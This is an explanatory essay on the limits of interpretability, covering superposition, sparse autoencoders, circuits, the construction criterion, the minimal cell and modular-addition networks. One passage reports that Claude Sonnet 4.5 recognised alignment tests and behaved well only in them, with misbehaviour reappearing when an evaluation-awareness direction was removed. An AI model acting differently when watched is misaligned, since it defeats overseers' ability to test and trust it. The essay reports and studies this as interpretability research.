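# Is Interpretability Enough to Understand Advanced AI Systems?

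## What there is to understand in a trained network

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internals produce its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks that take in text as strings of numbers and predict the next word. Developers write the training procedure and the architecture, which fixes the operations and their order. Training, rather than the developers, sets the weights, the fixed numbers that determine what the operations do to a given text.

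Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how a language model is trained. The weights start out random. The model predicts the word that follows a snippet of text, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answer slightly more likely, and this repeats trillions of times. The trained model can have billions or even trillions of weights that nobody picked. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the work to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can water and weed a plant and still have no idea how it works.

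Anyone who holds a trained network's file can read every weight and record every activation, the numbers the network computes from its weights on a given input. They can also change either and watch what happens. No neuroscientist has this kind of access to a brain. But these numbers do not by themselves explain how the network works. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that researchers have a complete description of a network that sorts photographs, yet cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog except by referring to the weights.

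### A network small enough to read

Two neurons are enough to illustrate most of the terms the field uses. A neuron is a place in the network that holds one computed number. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colour as an example. The input is three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. The network has to compress these into two neurons and then recover the three numbers.

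It can do so by giving each colour an arrow in the plane. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so the arrows point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. To encode a colour, the network multiplies each arrow by the amount of that colour and adds the results. To decode, it measures how far the resulting point lies along each arrow and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU. The network's six weights are the coordinates of the arrows. The table shows the calculation for five inputs.

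| Input (red, green, blue) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Output with neuron 2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Green (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.87 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Blue (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.87 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Yellow (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.87 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| White (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

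A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. Here the features are the three colours and the directions are the arrows. Neither neuron stands for a single colour; neuron 2, for example, goes up for green and down for blue. Such neurons are common in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning, describes a single neuron that may fire on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call it superposition when a network stores more features than it has neurons.

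The last two rows show the errors this scheme can introduce. Yellow comes back at half strength, and white comes back as black. The scheme works only if few features are active at once, a condition researchers call sparsity. When features are sparse, a network can represent many more of them than it has neurons. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, if the directions are spread as evenly as possible, *d* neurons are enough to pick out any combination of on-or-off features from a much larger set, so long as the number switched on at one time stays around the square root of *d*.

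People chose the arrows in the colour example, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can find similar arrangements on its own. The researchers trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, in directions that overlapped. The team warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition is the standard picture of what goes on inside a language model, but researchers still do not know whether it is true or just a convenient description.

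The last column of the table shows the effect of ablating neuron 2. In an ablation, someone removes a part of the network, or replaces its activation with a neutral value, to see what changes. Here the result for pure red does not change, but green and blue become indistinguishable. So neuron 2 separates green from blue, and the network handles pure red entirely through neuron 1. The path from the red input through neuron 1 to the red output is a very small example of a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that someone claims carries out a particular behaviour. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts that cause a behaviour and how they interact.

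Ablation results are harder to interpret in a large model. Researchers have found many separate clusters of components doing exactly the same thing, as Quanta Magazine reports, and have seen other components take over the job of one they had switched off. An ablation that changes nothing therefore does not prove that the part was unused.

Unlike in the colour example, researchers studying a real model aren't given the arrows. They have only a cloud of activations and must infer the directions from it. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An SAE with three dictionary entries, trained on activations from many pure colours of varying brightness, should settle on the three arrows, since all the points lie along them. Researchers would still have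 to work out which colour each arrow represents.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by nearly thirty researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, divides this kind of reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. SAEs help with the first step, but they reproduce the network's activations imperfectly. They assume that features are sparse and lie along straight directions, though some features are not straight directions. They describe activations rather than the mechanism, which is in the weights. Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature, which is what an SAE is supposed to find.

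### Four things a person might understand

When people argue about whether anyone "understands" these systems, they often have different objects in mind. At least four are worth keeping apart.

One thing to understand is the training code. Lillicrap and Kording observe that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and they hold that this code is what people understand best about the network. The code for a language model can also be short. In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released microgpt, a single Python file that trains a small language model and generates text with it, using only Python's standard library. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes his opening comment: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." A patient student can follow every line. But training on a list of some 32,000 first names produces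 4,192 weights, and a student who understands the whole file still does not know what a particular weight does.

Someone might instead understand the general principles by which such a system can work. The triangle of arrows is one such principle. It explains how two neurons can hold three features in any network that uses the trick, and a person can grasp it without examining a trained model. Few such principles are known for large models. Researchers have proposed several mathematical theories of why networks can handle inputs that were not in their training data, but Sharkey and colleagues find that none has yet given interpretability researchers objects they can readily use. We also lack general principles that explain how a language model holds a conversation, which no program could do for decades.

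Another thing to understand is the mechanism behind a single behaviour. Researchers have succeeded at this mostly in small networks. For example, a small transformer (the architecture that language models use) learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as people would. Researchers identified the method only after training, by analysing the network's internals.

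The hardest thing to understand is the whole trained model, which means knowing everything it would do on any input, and why. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superhuman AI, compares today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant, and roughly what would happen if one were changed. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that interpretability has so far achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they admit they did not calculate the figure. The comparison holds even if the figure is discounted, because engineers put each part of Deep Blue there for a reason they knew, and nobody did that for a language model.

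Understanding one of these objects does not always mean understanding another, as the colour network shows. Someone who tested it only on pure colours would have a correct mechanism for each of red, green and blue, but would not expect the network to output black for white.

### Sufficient for what?

Sharkey and colleagues offer the most useful definition of understanding here. They propose that understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one. Understanding is then an ability that other people can test, rather than a feeling of insight.

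Predicting what a network will do on arbitrary inputs requires understanding something close to the whole trained model, while a practical goal may require understanding very little of it. So nobody can say whether an understanding is sufficient without saying what it is for.

A true account of one mechanism can be enough for science. Researchers can learn something about how networks compute from the modular addition result, even though no one needs a neural network to add and other parts of that network may remain obscure.

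Repairing a network is a different goal, and it requires finding a change that works. In late 2024, language models often said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* describes how researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, looked inside Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for the activations that ran high when it gave this answer. Some of the strongest also ran high on dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 if both are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly, so they didn't need to know how it compares numbers in general to fix the error.

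Showing that a model is safe is harder than repairing it, because a safety claim is usually a claim that something will not happen, so it has to cover inputs and parts of the network that nobody has examined. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a case that illustrates the difference. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers then subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being under evaluation, which they had derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team concludes that "partial understanding sufficed", and it was clearly enough to expose a broken test.

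It would not have been enough to certify the model. The same team notes in passing that the subtracted direction might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case the intervention caused some of the bad behaviour it seemed to uncover. They doubt that this happened, but ruling it out would take more knowledge of the model's internals than the intervention required. So would establishing that the model does not misbehave in other ways on inputs outside the tests. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, does not expect interpretability alone to support such a claim. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, he called for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

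Two statements from December 2025 propose different aims for the field. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues for trying "to fully understand how neural networks work". He grants that no one has a watertight definition of full understanding and that it may be impossible, but gives two reasons to try. First, when several explanations fit a model's behaviour, for instance when it may be scheming, knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find the right one. Second, a safety method that works for reasons nobody understands may stop working at any time, which matters because future systems will probably be very different from today's. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had by then given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. The team calls even a near-complete version "far out of reach" and unnecessary. It argues that researchers should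 pick a task that matters for safety, try the simplest method first, and judge their understanding by whether it gets the task done. It still considers the ambitious programme worth pursuing as one approach among several.

The ambitious and pragmatic aims may differ less than their names suggest. One reader, replying to Gao's essay, objects that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model would overturn the answer, which brings back all the detail one hoped to leave out. If the ambitious camp settles for answers that are merely more robust than the pragmatic ones, the reader adds, it is unclear why the result should still count as ambitious. Gao's own examples of progress are partial, since they are circuits for single behaviours in small models that his team trained to be easy to read.

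## Does understanding a system require being able to build it?

A pragmatic researcher can call an understanding good enough when the task gets done. Anyone who wants more than that, as Gao does, needs another way to tell real understanding from the feeling of it. One old proposal, the construction criterion, is that a person understands a system only if they could build it, or its equivalent, from what they know. This test is appealing because it is hard to fake, since a machine built on a mistaken idea usually doesn't work.

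### Vico, Feynman and the broken radio

The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico gave the idea its classic form in 1710, when he wrote that the true and the made are interchangeable. He held that people can be certain about geometry because they make its figures and definitions, but cannot know nature in the same way because God made it. He later extended the principle to laws and institutions, which people can hope to know from the inside because they made them.

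The physicist Richard Feynman left a shorter version on his blackboard at Caltech when he died in 1988: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." He had also written a reminder to know how to solve every problem that has been solved. By "create" he probably meant working out a result from scratch on paper instead of following someone else's derivation.

Feynman's claim was that understanding a thing requires being able to build it, which leaves open whether someone could build it without understanding it. Vico went further and held that making a thing also brings knowledge of it. Neural networks are awkward for Vico's claim but not for Feynman's, because companies build them all the time.

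The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik considered repairing a system, which is easier than building one. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio with the methods they use on cells. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Eventually they would find a part whose removal silences the radio, and name it. But a radio can also fail because its adjustable parts are out of tune, and then every part looks normal. An engineer can fix this using a diagram that gives the connections and quantities in a standard notation, which anyone trained can use to make calculations. Lazebnik thought biologists needed a language like that.

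Lazebnik's biologists are performing ablations. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did the same to a simulation of the 6502, the processor in the Apple I, while it ran three video games. Deleting certain transistors stopped Donkey Kong but not the other two games. The engineers who designed the 6502 know that its transistors carry out simple general-purpose operations that aren't specific to Donkey Kong. A neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might have concluded that some of its cells were specific to the game.

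### A program that can talk

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has stated the construction criterion for language models. He doesn't understand how GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, can talk, and he compares himself to a seventeenth-century scholar looking at a moving Toyota Corolla. The scholar needs the idea of a combustion engine, and a description of every plate and cable would not help him much. Bushnaq wants a sketch of Python code that could talk and that he could write himself, without a numerical optimiser.

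This condition rules out programs like microgpt. A student can write microgpt from memory, but its ability to produce language comes entirely from the optimiser, the part of the training code that adjusts the weights. Lillicrap and Kording described much the same goal in 2019. They imagined an "intermediate language" in which people could write a network that recognises images or plays Go without training it, but said that nobody could yet offer one.

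Of the several people who replied to Bushnaq, one doubted that the code he wants exists. This person guessed there may be a rough sketch that would disappoint him, and perhaps also an enormously complex account that would illuminate anyone able to absorb it all. Another suspected that language models are vast collections of rules of thumb, learned and tuned during training. On that view, a network contains a clean algorithm only where the task has one, as modular addition does.

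Lillicrap and Kording give an argument for this kind of doubt. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, although people have written instruction books for a very long time. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good Go play as heavy-tailed, meaning that after someone has learned any small number of them, the rest still carry a lot of information about how to play better. Recognising objects may be similar. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones, and no principle yields these facts. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily shrink image-classification networks below about 100,000 parameters, and the shrunken networks were no easier to interpret.

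This is good evidence that a complete program for talking could not be short, but weaker evidence against a sketch of one. The facts about balloons could sit in a large table, and the code that looks them up and combines them might still fit on a few pages. The Go example is harder to answer this way, because the skill consists of many small rules, and moving them into a table may leave no compact program behind. Nobody knows whether talking is more like Go or more like looking up and combining facts.

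One reader suggested testing this on the TinyStories models, which researchers trained on simple children's stories. Some have only one or two layers and still write recognisable, if rambling, English. The one-layer model has about 21 million weights. A second reader guessed that translating such a model into ordinary code would produce tens or hundreds of megabytes of tangled instructions. A third thought the smallest model might rely mostly on statistics about which words follow which, in which case we could learn little about GPT-4 from a full account of it.

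Another reply relaxed Bushnaq's demand. Its writer might be content to know the principles by which GPT-4 talks, without being able to write a machine that talks equally well. The test would be to build a toy machine that speaks a toy language. This version still guards against self-deception, because the toy has to run, and it does not require anyone to write out everything GPT-4 knows. But the toy may work on different principles from GPT-4. ELIZA, a 1960s program, held short conversations by matching patterns in what people typed and turning their statements into questions. Its author understood it completely, but that understanding does not explain how GPT-4 works.

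The criterion also has no pass mark. A reader asked Bushnaq how much worse than GPT-4 his program could be, across how many of GPT-4's abilities, and how many lines of code he would allow. The answers matter because a program that handles greetings is easy to write, but one that matches GPT-4 on legal questions may be impossible to write.

### Compressing the explanation

In one reply, a researcher who had worked on formal proofs about how networks behave questioned whether the length of a program is the right thing to care about. On this view, the thing to compress is the explanation, and its uncompressed form is a complete record of the network's calculations on all its training data. A scholar who knew that a spark can jump between two pieces of metal, and that petrol burns and expands, could follow a description of the Corolla frame by frame and would eventually agree that it can move.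 He would then have to fit the explanation into his head. People already have the equivalent basic knowledge for neural networks, since every step is ordinary arithmetic.

This correction is useful because it separates the size of the system from the size of the account a person has to follow. It is also largely a concession to Bushnaq, who complained that nobody has an account small enough for one person to hold in mind. Jason Gross explains in an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), that his project began as an attempt to get proofs about networks and became a way to measure the quality of mechanistic explanations, with a shorter proof counting as evidence of a better explanation.

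Daniel Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, holds that to understand something is to have a compact representation of it, a kernel, and to be able to generate from that kernel whatever information one needs. On this account, someone who understands a system must be able to produce information about it but need not be able to build it.

However, compression alone is too weak a requirement. *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* gives the example of a ZIP file of a network's weights, which is smaller than the original and reproduces it exactly, but making one would not count as interpreting the network. The essay proposes that a useful compression should be locally decodable, meaning that someone can answer a question about one part of the network by examining a small portion of the compressed version. A ZIP file does not meet this requirement because it has to be unpacked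 first.

The ZIP file is also a problem for the construction criterion, because anyone who has it can "build" the network in seconds. The criterion is only interesting if the builder must work from what they know rather than copy numbers from a disk.

### Four kinds of building

People who argue about the construction criterion tend to mean different things by "building". They may mean training a system, writing an equivalent one by hand, rebuilding a particular system part by part, or altering it and correctly predicting what will change. The colour network from the previous section, which represents three colours with two neurons, is small enough for us to try all four on it.

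| Ability | Applied to the colour network | What the person may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Training a system | Write code that trains two neurons to store three colours | Which arrows the training found |
| Writing an equivalent | Write a program that copies the three input numbers to the output | Why the network returns black for white |
| Rebuilding it part by part | Choose the three arrows and the ReLU step by hand, and get the same outputs, errors included | Why training arrived at this arrangement |
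| Altering it predictably | Say in advance that moving the blue arrow onto the green one makes both colours come back as (0, 1, 1) | What would follow from changes of other kinds |

The copying program does the network's job better than the network does, but it is useless as an account of the network because it never makes the network's mistakes. Similarly, a programmer can do modular addition in one line of code, but that line doesn't use the waves that the trained transformer uses. So even if Bushnaq wrote his Python sketch and it talked fluently, he would know one way a machine can talk but would still have to show that GPT-4 does it that way.

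His sketch might still be valuable, because a scholar who understands one combustion engine is much better prepared to work out how the next one runs. Similarly, no one yet has a detailed account of any method by which a program could talk like GPT-4, and having one would give researchers something specific to look for in the weights.

Rebuilding a model part by part requires knowledge of that particular model. It takes much more work, and nobody has come close to doing it for a large model. Changing a model in predictable ways is closest to Lazebnik's repair and to Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding, and people can do it one behaviour at a time. For example, Transluce researchers corrected Llama's mistake about 9.11 and 9.9, though they could not have written Llama by hand.

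### Stars and weather

Understanding a system does not require being able to literally build it, since physicists know why the sun shines and nobody can build a sun. Their explanation has also been severely tested. In the 1960s they calculated how many neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with anything, should reach Earth from the nuclear reactions in the sun's core. A detector in a South Dakota gold mine caught only about a third of that number. For some thirty years, physicists did not know whether their account of the sun or their account of neutrinos was wrong. Around 2001, experiments showed that neutrinos change type on the way to Earth, that the first detector had missed the changed ones, and that the total across all types matched the prediction.

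A defender of the criterion can reasonably answer that physicists do build the sun, as equations and computer models. But "build" then means something like "derive the behaviour from principles one knows", and the criterion becomes a test of prediction. Weather forecasters cannot make a storm, but they pass that kind of test when they compute tomorrow's winds from the physics of moving air.

A working simulation is not always evidence that its builders understand the system. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network trained on about four decades of weather records. It forecast up to ten days ahead and beat the leading conventional system on most of the measures its developers compared. GraphCast does the same job as the older physics-based programs, but it is poorer evidence of understanding. Physicists put their knowledge of the atmosphere into the older programs, so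 building those was good evidence that they understood the weather. Building GraphCast is poor evidence of this because its developers could have done it while knowing far less meteorology.

Someone can also understand a system, such as the weather, without being able to predict it for long. Detailed forecasts stop being useful after about two weeks because tiny measurement errors grow, even where the physics is right. Measurement error is less of a problem for interpretability researchers, who can read every number in a network exactly. When they fail to predict its output, the usual reason is that the calculation is too complicated for them to follow.

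### The minimal cell

Biologists have come closest to testing in a laboratory whether people who build a system understand it. In 2010, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute assembled the complete genome of a simple bacterium from synthetic DNA and transplanted it into a cell of a related species. The cell then lived and multiplied under the control of the synthetic genome. The researchers had encoded several quotations in the DNA, including a slight misquotation of Feynman's sentence.

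The team next tried to strip the genome down to the genes the cell cannot do without. Their first design, based mainly on what molecular biologists knew about a cell's needs, did not produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes at random and recorded which disruptions killed the cells or slowed their growth. By 2016 this had led them to JCVI-syn3.0, a living cell with 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow on its own in the laboratory. They could not say what 149 of those genes did. For some they could guess the general function, such as carrying an unknown substance across the membrane, but for others they had no idea.

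The team thus did not understand nearly a third of the parts, even though it had written out the whole list letter by letter. It had found by trial and error what it could not work out from knowledge, much as an optimiser finds the weights of a language model. The team had tried to build its first design from knowledge, and learned from the design's failure that this knowledge had gaps. The construction criterion is useful for revealing such gaps.

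Biologists have since closed some of the gaps. By 2019 researchers had mapped nearly all the chemistry of JCVI-syn3A, a slightly larger and sturdier version of the cell, and had reduced the number of genes with unclear functions to roughly 90. JCVI-syn3.0 cells divide into wildly different shapes and sizes, and in 2021 another group found that putting back seven genes restores normal division. Two were already known to take part in division. Of the others, one makes an enzyme that acts on an unknown substance, and four make membrane proteins whose function nobody knew. The researchers could therefore repair the cell before they could explain why the repair worked. A year later a computer model of JCVI-syn3A's metabolism and gene activity produced about the same doubling time as that measured in living cells.

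So being able to build the cell was not the same as understanding it, though it clearly helped. Researchers had stripped the cell down as far as they could, and they could delete or restore any gene to test an idea. Interpretability researchers can likewise change any weight in a model, but they lack a similarly stripped-down system to study, because the models people most want to understand keep getting bigger.

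Vico could reply that nobody made the minimal cell in his sense, because the team copied most of the design from nature and pruned it. Likewise, developers write a language model's training code and know it well, but nobody makes the weights in this sense. Read this way, his principle fits the facts quite well, including Deep Blue, whose engineers could explain the numbers they chose. But it then applies only to things that people have designed piece by piece, and even there only roughly, since programmers can spend a week looking for a bug in their own code.

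### Knowing how a network learned

If people know best what they made, the way to understand a network may be through the code that trains it, as Lillicrap and Kording argue. They reason that researchers can vary the architecture, the learning rule or the loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce, and use the variants to solve new problems. The trained weights alone are much less useful. Someone who had the weights of an image classifier but knew nothing about how it had learned could use it for its one task and little else.

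Lillicrap and Kording also reject the common hope that somewhere between the learning rule and the weights there is a compact description of how the trained system works. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure, without tracking its atoms, because the atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain, however, may be unique and may carry effects from the animal's whole life. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that where the world has no compact description, no compact description of the system will be able to do the task. They advise neuroscientists to study how brains develop and learn, and they leave open whether anyone could ever understand a trained network.

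Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, reply that understanding a network's code is different from understanding the network. Their piece is short, self-published and written in numbered aphorisms, with no experiments, but it contains a good objection. If a network had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code, people would still understand the code better, so brevity cannot be what makes code understandable. Ierusalem and Senin argue that code is understandable because a programmer can trace a mistake in it through every level up to its effects, while nobody can always do this for a mistake in a network's architecture. They propose a test. If someone claims that the best model for a task has 100 layers, a person who really understood networks could answer that 101 would be better. That person could also predict from a trained network's properties how well it will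 perform a given task.

Lillicrap and Kording say that their kind of understanding supports useful predictions, and predictions of averages have been good. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, its average error in guessing the next word, from models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI fitted a curve to the smaller models' results, so the forecast rests more on measured regularities in training than on a deduction from the learning rule.

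The results are much worse for a particular model's behavior. The linguists Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen demonstrated this in 2019 with BERT, an early language model from Google. They further trained 100 copies of BERT to determine whether one sentence follows from another, using the same code and data each time and varying only random details, such as the order of the examples. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on a standard test. But on sentence pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

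Someone who knew the training code and data perfectly would have known the same things about the copy that scored 0% as about the copy that scored 66%. The code, the data and the random choices made in training do together determine the weights, so this person could repeat the training run and test the result. But like unpacking the ZIP file, that only produces the model again, and the person would still have to examine it from the start.

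Knowing how a model was trained is more helpful for explaining its behavior after someone has observed it than for predicting it. Llama learned from text that contains many dates and Bible verses, so its mistake about 9.11 makes sense in hindsight, but nobody seems to have predicted it from the training data.

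## Networks rebuilt by hand or as readable code

Researchers have rebuilt a few networks, or parts of them, from what they learned by examining the weights. These attempts to put the construction criterion into practice have worked well for shapes and sums but badly for language.

### Curve detectors

Google researchers built InceptionV1, an image classifier, in 2014. Ten neurons in one of its early layers detect curves, each in a different orientation. A group that included Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah chose these neurons to test whether people can understand a network at all. *Curve Detectors* explains that most researchers already accepted that the first layer of an image network often contains Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle, and curves are only a modest step beyond edges. Artificial curves are also easy to generate for experiments.

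In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the network's weights to work out how it detects curves. Edge filters feed neurons that detect rough lines. These feed neurons that detect cleaner lines and slight curves, which in turn feed the curve detectors. At each stage, a neuron that detects a shape has positive weights from neurons that detect smaller pieces of that shape's outline. An arch detector, for instance, would have positive weights from neurons that detect rising lines on the left, flat lines at the top and falling lines on the right. Each family of neurons consists of near copies of one neuron, turned to different angles, so someone who understands one copy understands the rest. This cuts the amount to explain by a factor of about fifty.

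Olah then wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to these rules, without copying the original weights. It set about 50,000 weights, for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The team showed synthetic curves of many radii and orientations to the hand-written detectors and the original ones, and both sets responded in about the same way.

The hand-written curve detectors are good evidence that the team had the geometry right, since no optimiser chose their weights. They are weaker evidence about how well a whole classifier would work with them in place. The natural detectors respond to a curve largely regardless of its colour or texture. The hand-written ones lacked this robustness, so the team's account left out part of the real mechanism.

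InceptionV1's curve detection turned out to involve more than the ten neurons. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found more curve features, at orientations in the gaps between the known detectors. Some neurons that nobody had been able to interpret contribute to features that people can interpret. Even a perfect copy of the ten detectors would therefore have been an incomplete account of how InceptionV1 detects curves.

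### Addition on a clock

Modular addition allows a more complete test, because the whole network does only one thing. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The method the network learned is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, with 12 in place of 113. Suppose the sum is 9 + 5.

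1. The network turns each number into a position on a circle. With 30 degrees to the hour, 9 sits at 270 degrees and 5 at 150 degrees. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.
2. It combines the two positions using the school identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The result is (0.5, 0.87), which is the position of 60 degrees, or 2 on the clock.
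3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the result. Here 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins.

On a circle with 113 positions the neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so the answer next to the right one would score 0.998 and a little noise could tip the result. The trained network avoids this by using five circles at once. Moving from one number to the next means moving 14 positions round the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions round the others. The score for an answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* is roughly

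Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where each αₖ is a number that sets how much that circle counts. The right answer scores 1 on every circle. The answer next to it scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If all five circles count equally, the totals are 5 for the right answer and about −2 for its neighbour.

Nanda's team tested this account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas. Of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula built from one circle's sines and cosines. When the team replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, the loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change. The weighted sum above accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's final scores, and replacing the scores with that sum reduced the loss to about a fifth of what it had been. Deleting any one of the five frequencies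 made the results much worse, while deleting everything except those five improved them.

Few accounts of a trained network are as complete as this one, but the formula outperforms the network, so it is not an exact copy. The remaining 5% of the variation includes whatever makes the network slightly less certain than the formula, and the other 79 neurons fit less closely. These unexplained parts hardly matter here, because the network gets the answers right with or without them. They would matter more in a model whose rare errors were the main concern. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has also built small models by hand that outperform trained ones it cannot fully explain.

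The account also revealed gradual learning that did not show in the network's answers. The network got its training pairs right early on but failed on the other pairs for around 10,000 passes through the data, then quite suddenly succeeded, a pattern called grokking. The team measured how well the network did at each stage with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400 the circle method grew steadily inside it, although accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only in the last phase, as training removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues could see this afterwards but had no way to predict when the jump would come.

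### The Clock and the Pizza

A programmer who has read that account can write a modular adder that works on circles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some small transformers with perfect accuracy on the task work differently.

Zhong's team called the method described above the Clock. It requires multiplying numbers derived from one input by numbers derived from the other, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in the text draws on the others. The team trained one standard transformer and another with attention held constant, using 59 in place of 113. Both reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles, but the one with constant attention used a different procedure, which the team named the Pizza.

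The Pizza starts by averaging the two positions. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 7. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line joining 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line, and these lines divide the disc into slices, so the network can get the answer by finding which line is nearest the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to make from ReLU.

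The two procedures give different scores. On a single circle, with *w* standing for the angle between one number and the next, they are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm gets smaller as the inputs get further apart on the circle. The table shows the correct answer's score for four sums that all equal 2.

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Hours between the inputs | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
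|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the inputs are on opposite sides, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 3 and 9, which add up to 0, so a network with one circle could not distinguish the two sums. The trained network gets around this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong's team left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. Accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with all six.

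The team isolated one circle and compared the network's scores with each formula to decide which procedure the network was using. For the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. A wrong explanation can therefore fit fairly well, and a researcher who had only thought of the Clock might have attributed the remaining quarter to noise.

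The difference also shows up when someone changes the network. If a researcher reduces each network to one circle, the Clock network's accuracy does not depend on how far apart the inputs are, while the Pizza network's accuracy drops to zero at certain distances. Someone who wrote a Clock by hand and believed it matched a Pizza network would predict every answer of the intact network correctly but be wrong about the reduced one.

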